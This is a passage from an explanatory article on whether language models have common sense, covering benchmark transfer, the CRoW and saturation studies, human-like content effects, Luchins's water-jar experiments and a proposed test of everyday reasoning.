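Losses on PIQA look small partly because it has only two options, so even a model reduced to guessing would lose only 34%. Training on a different benchmark never lowered PIQA scores by more than 17%, but RoBERTa lost half its advantage over guessing when it trained on CycIC instead of PIQA. Still, every score stayed above chance, so something the models learned from each benchmark carried over to the others.

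Training on a benchmark didn't always help, even on that benchmark's own questions. In one aNLI item, Alice needs a new computer and is upset to leave the store without one. The model trained on aNLI chose the explanation that she had searched the store for a broken computer. The models trained on the other four benchmarks all chose the sensible explanation, that she couldn't find one at a good price.

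These results justify doubts about the leaderboards of 2020, where fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa held many of the top places. They are weaker evidence about current assistants, because companies don't train those on just one benchmark. Fine-tuning may have caused part of the loss in performance. Ma, Ilievski and colleagues warn in *Exploring Strategies for Generalizable Commonsense Reasoning with Pre-trained Models* that fine-tuning can make a model overfit to one task and forget what it learned before.

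### Common sense inside practical tasks

Outside a benchmark, common sense is usually part of some other job, such as translating a text or summarising a conversation. *CRoW* (Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tests models on six such tasks. For most of them, annotators identified everyday knowledge connecting a text with a suitable response, then changed a few words so that the response violated that knowledge, for example by having someone get fired instead of promoted. The model judges whether each response is suitable.

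GPT-4 scored 72.7 out of 100 on individual responses, compared with 90.7 for people. When credit required judging every response to a text correctly, GPT-4 scored 45.0 and people 84.0. This second measure is similar to paired scoring but stricter, and it magnifies small differences. On the task of recognising unsafe advice, which has nearly eight responses for each situation, GPT-4 trailed people by 8 points on individual responses but by 42 points on whole situations.

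GPT-4 scored only about 54, close to guessing, on translation from English into each of French, German and Russian, which also lowered its average. Without the translation tasks, it scored 83.1 on individual responses, against 93.1 for people. The human scores come from two experts who could discuss their disagreements, so they are closer to an upper limit than to an ordinary person's score.

When Ismayilzada and colleagues gave GPT-4 the relevant everyday fact along with each item, its score rose by less than two points. Few of the errors therefore came from failing to recall that fact, although an item may have required other facts. Asking GPT-4 to think step by step lowered its score on dialogue, where it sometimes defended an absurd reply by arguing that the speaker could be sarcastic.

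### When every leading model scores near the top

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models all score close to its ceiling and their scores no longer differ reliably. They examined 60 text benchmarks and found 29 with high or very high saturation. Their index is:

S = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the gap's standard error, which measures how much the gap could vary by chance. The saturation score, S, is 1 when there is no gap and approaches 0 as R grows. Saturation counts as high when S is at least 0.7, which means the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors.

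The figure of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues counted questions. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, they treated a test with n questions as if it had only √n, so 10,000 questions count as 100. If the best model scored 95% on a test of that size and the fifth-best 93%, the index would just reach 0.7. With all 10,000 questions counted, the gap would be almost six standard errors, far too large to be due to chance. When they used the real numbers of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though the ranking from least to most saturated changed little.

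Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation is not bad in itself. Scores near the ceiling may mean that models have mastered a skill if the benchmark measures it well, but they may hide weaknesses if the benchmark is too small or too shallow. Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented problems, such as wrong answers in the key or overlap with training data.

The sceptic is therefore right that a high score on many of these benchmarks is weak evidence that models understand a situation. But that isn't evidence that they don't understand it. The sceptic's argument for that conclusion relies on its second step, the drop in accuracy after small changes, and people's accuracy can drop in the same way.

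### People reason better about beer than about letters

An argument's logical validity depends only on its form, but psychologists have long known that people are also influenced by its content. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) compared people with five models, including DeepMind's Chinchilla and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, on new versions of three classic tasks.

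In the Wason selection task, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and people must choose which to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Most people choose D and 3, but the correct choice is D and 7, because a 7 with a D on its back would break the rule. People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. The logic is the same, but it is easy to see that one should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

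The models also did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, and the difference was statistically reliable for three of the five. The models were generally more accurate than the people, most of whom did no better than chance.

In another task, people and models judged whether a conclusion follows from two premises. For example, if all students read and some people who read are professors, it doesn't follow that some students are professors. Replacing "are professors" with "write essays" gives an equally invalid argument, but people are much more likely to accept it because its conclusion, that some students write essays, is believable. All five models showed the same bias. "Walk to a place 50 metres away" is also a believable conclusion, so a model may accept it without checking whether it suits the purpose of the trip.

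An answer that changes with the content doesn't by itself show that a model has no grasp of the problem, since people show content effects too and few would say that about them. But people did well on WinoVenti's exceptions, so human error can't excuse BERT-large's failures there. Similar errors may also have different causes. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may have copied mistakes from human writing, or that people and models may both have learned to rely on content because most situations they meet are believable. On the card task, the models' mistakes were partly different from people's. The models chose the matching card less often, and more often chose a card like F, which can't break the rule.

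### Luchins's water jars

The psychologist Abraham Luchins showed in 1942 how quickly a successful method can stop people from noticing a better one. His participants had to measure out an amount of water with three jars. The problems in the table come from a later version in *Mind the Trap* (Greenberg, Reiner and Meiran, 2012), which reuses some of Luchins's problems.

| Type of problem | Jars A, B and C | Goal | B − A − 2C gives | Short solution |
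|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 100 | None |
| Both methods work | 15, 39, 3 | 18 | 18 | A + C |
| Practised method fails | 14, 39, 8 | 6 | 9 | A − C |

After five practice problems that all required B − A − 2C, most people kept using this formula when A + C would have worked. Nearly everyone who skipped the practice found the short solution. Some people then failed the problem that the formula can't solve, although it requires only one subtraction. When Luchins told 98 schoolchildren that the test was timed and would affect their grades, only three solved that problem.

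People can keep using the wrong method even when they are looking for another one. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* describes an experiment in which people thought aloud and kept starting with the wrong element of the problem. Practice over a career may have a similar effect. According to *Unconditional Perseveration of the Short-Term Mental Set in Chunk Decomposition*, most doctors' errors don't come from a lack of medical knowledge. The models that repeated a familiar diagnosis after the decisive findings had changed may have made the same kind of mistake.

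The schoolchildren could obviously subtract 8 from 14. By the same reasoning, a model that gives the usual answer to an altered riddle may be able to understand the altered version. But Luchins also tested similar people who hadn't had the practice, and their success shows that the problems were easy and that the practice caused the trouble. Most studies of language models lack such a group. Researchers can't easily compare a leading assistant with an otherwise identical one that has never read the original riddle, so they have to infer the effect of familiarity from less direct comparisons.

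### How often do models fail in ordinary use?

Even if the failures reveal a real weakness, they may be rare. Suppose a model answers 99% of 100,000 everyday questions correctly. A researcher who collects the 1,000 it got wrong could publish a test on which the model scores zero. The score would be accurate, but it wouldn't measure how often the model makes mistakes on everyday questions.

SaliTrap and WinoVenti used milder forms of such selection. CORE-100 did not, but it deliberately included a misleading cue in every scenario. On most real errands, the obvious answer is right, and a model that always gave it would seldom cause trouble. None of these tests drew its questions at random from what people ask assistants, so none can provide an everyday error rate.

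This objection weakens the fourth step of the sceptical argument more than the third. Even if such situations are rare, a few carefully controlled pairs can show that a model doesn't reliably use the relevant fact, but not that it will often fail in new situations.

### An ability that appears only sometimes

Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. Fatigue, haste or a misleading question can spoil a competent person's performance. When Luchins warned people "Don't be blind", more than half switched to the short solution. The warning contained no arithmetic, so they must already have had the ability.

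Lampinen and colleagues found something similar in Chinchilla. In their simplest task, a model reads "If puddles are bigger than seas" and must choose between "seas are bigger than puddles" and "seas are smaller than puddles". Without instructions or examples, Chinchilla's answers depended heavily on what is true in reality. A few examples brought it close to a perfect score. The examples can hardly have taught it what "bigger" means, so they probably made it use knowledge it already had. On the harder tasks, though, examples helped only a little and the content effects remained.

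Someone defending the models could misuse the distinction between competence and performance by treating every failure as a lapse in performance. To make the claim of competence testable, they have to specify in advance the conditions in which the ability should appear, such as when the model has more time to reason or is given a neutral example. If the model still fails in those conditions, the claim is wrong.

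An ability that a model has but doesn't apply is also of limited use to someone asking for advice. A user who follows the model's advice to walk to the car wash arrives without the car, whether the model was unable to take the car into account or just failed to do so.

### Why can a model solve expert problems and miss easy ones?

Language models' success in mathematics suggests that they do more than repeat familiar associations. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of original, very difficult problems. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised version of Tier 4, the hardest level. The best score was about 5% when that level appeared in July 2025. Solving such problems seems to require long chains of correct reasoning.

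Mathematical skill doesn't necessarily carry over to the car-wash question. A good mathematical problem states every condition that matters, so the solver can ignore everything else, whereas the car-wash question leaves out the decisive condition. We could state the problem fully by adding that the car is at home, that it must be at the car wash to be washed, and that walking leaves it where it is. Only a trivial deduction would then remain. The difficulty is in supplying those statements, and mathematical skill mainly helps with the deduction that follows.

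A problem that looks hard gives a model reason to work through it at length, try several approaches and check the result, whereas a question about walking 50 metres seems to need no such effort. Training may widen this difference in effort, because a program can check and reward answers to mathematical problems but not most everyday advice.

Human expertise has similar limits. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study in which mathematics students and academic mathematicians solved fewer than half of the card problems with arbitrary rules. Those problems are fully stated, so a missing condition can't explain the errors. Evidently, skill in formal reasoning doesn't automatically transfer to a simple logic puzzle in an unfamiliar form.

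It is less clear that the best models still have a gap between mathematical ability and common sense. The well-documented failures on everyday problems come from models older than Astra, and SimpleBench scores have risen sharply since, so the two abilities may be improving together, though perhaps at different rates.

### What would happen during a power cut?

The sceptic and the critic of the argument make different predictions about a situation unlike those in existing tests. Suppose someone at home writes that the power has gone out and asks whether to look up repair times on a desktop computer with a large screen or on a phone. An ordinary desktop computer needs mains power, so the phone is the right choice. In a matched version, the heating has gone out instead, and the large screen is a good reason to use the computer.

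If models rely on associations, many should recommend the computer in both versions, because people often write that large screens are easier to read. Training on car-wash questions shouldn't help, since the two situations have no words or objects in common. Training on many questions about power cuts might correct the answer to the first version, but it could also lead a model to recommend the phone when only the heating is off. Accuracy should fall in any situation that people seldom describe.

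If models grasp such situations but don't always use what they know, most should get both versions right. Mistakes should increase as the text puts more emphasis on the large screen, and decrease when the model has time to reason. A general reminder to check whether each option would work should help with the power cut without making the model avoid the computer when the heating fails. Newer models should improve even on kinds of situation they weren't trained on.

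One question about a power cut can't decide between these views, because a model may have read about that exact problem. A fair test would need many unrelated situations, written after the model's training ended and selected without looking at any model's answers. People would also need to answer the same questions under the same time limits. Both views allow for some mistakes on such a test, but they differ on whether practice with one kind of situation would reduce mistakes in another.
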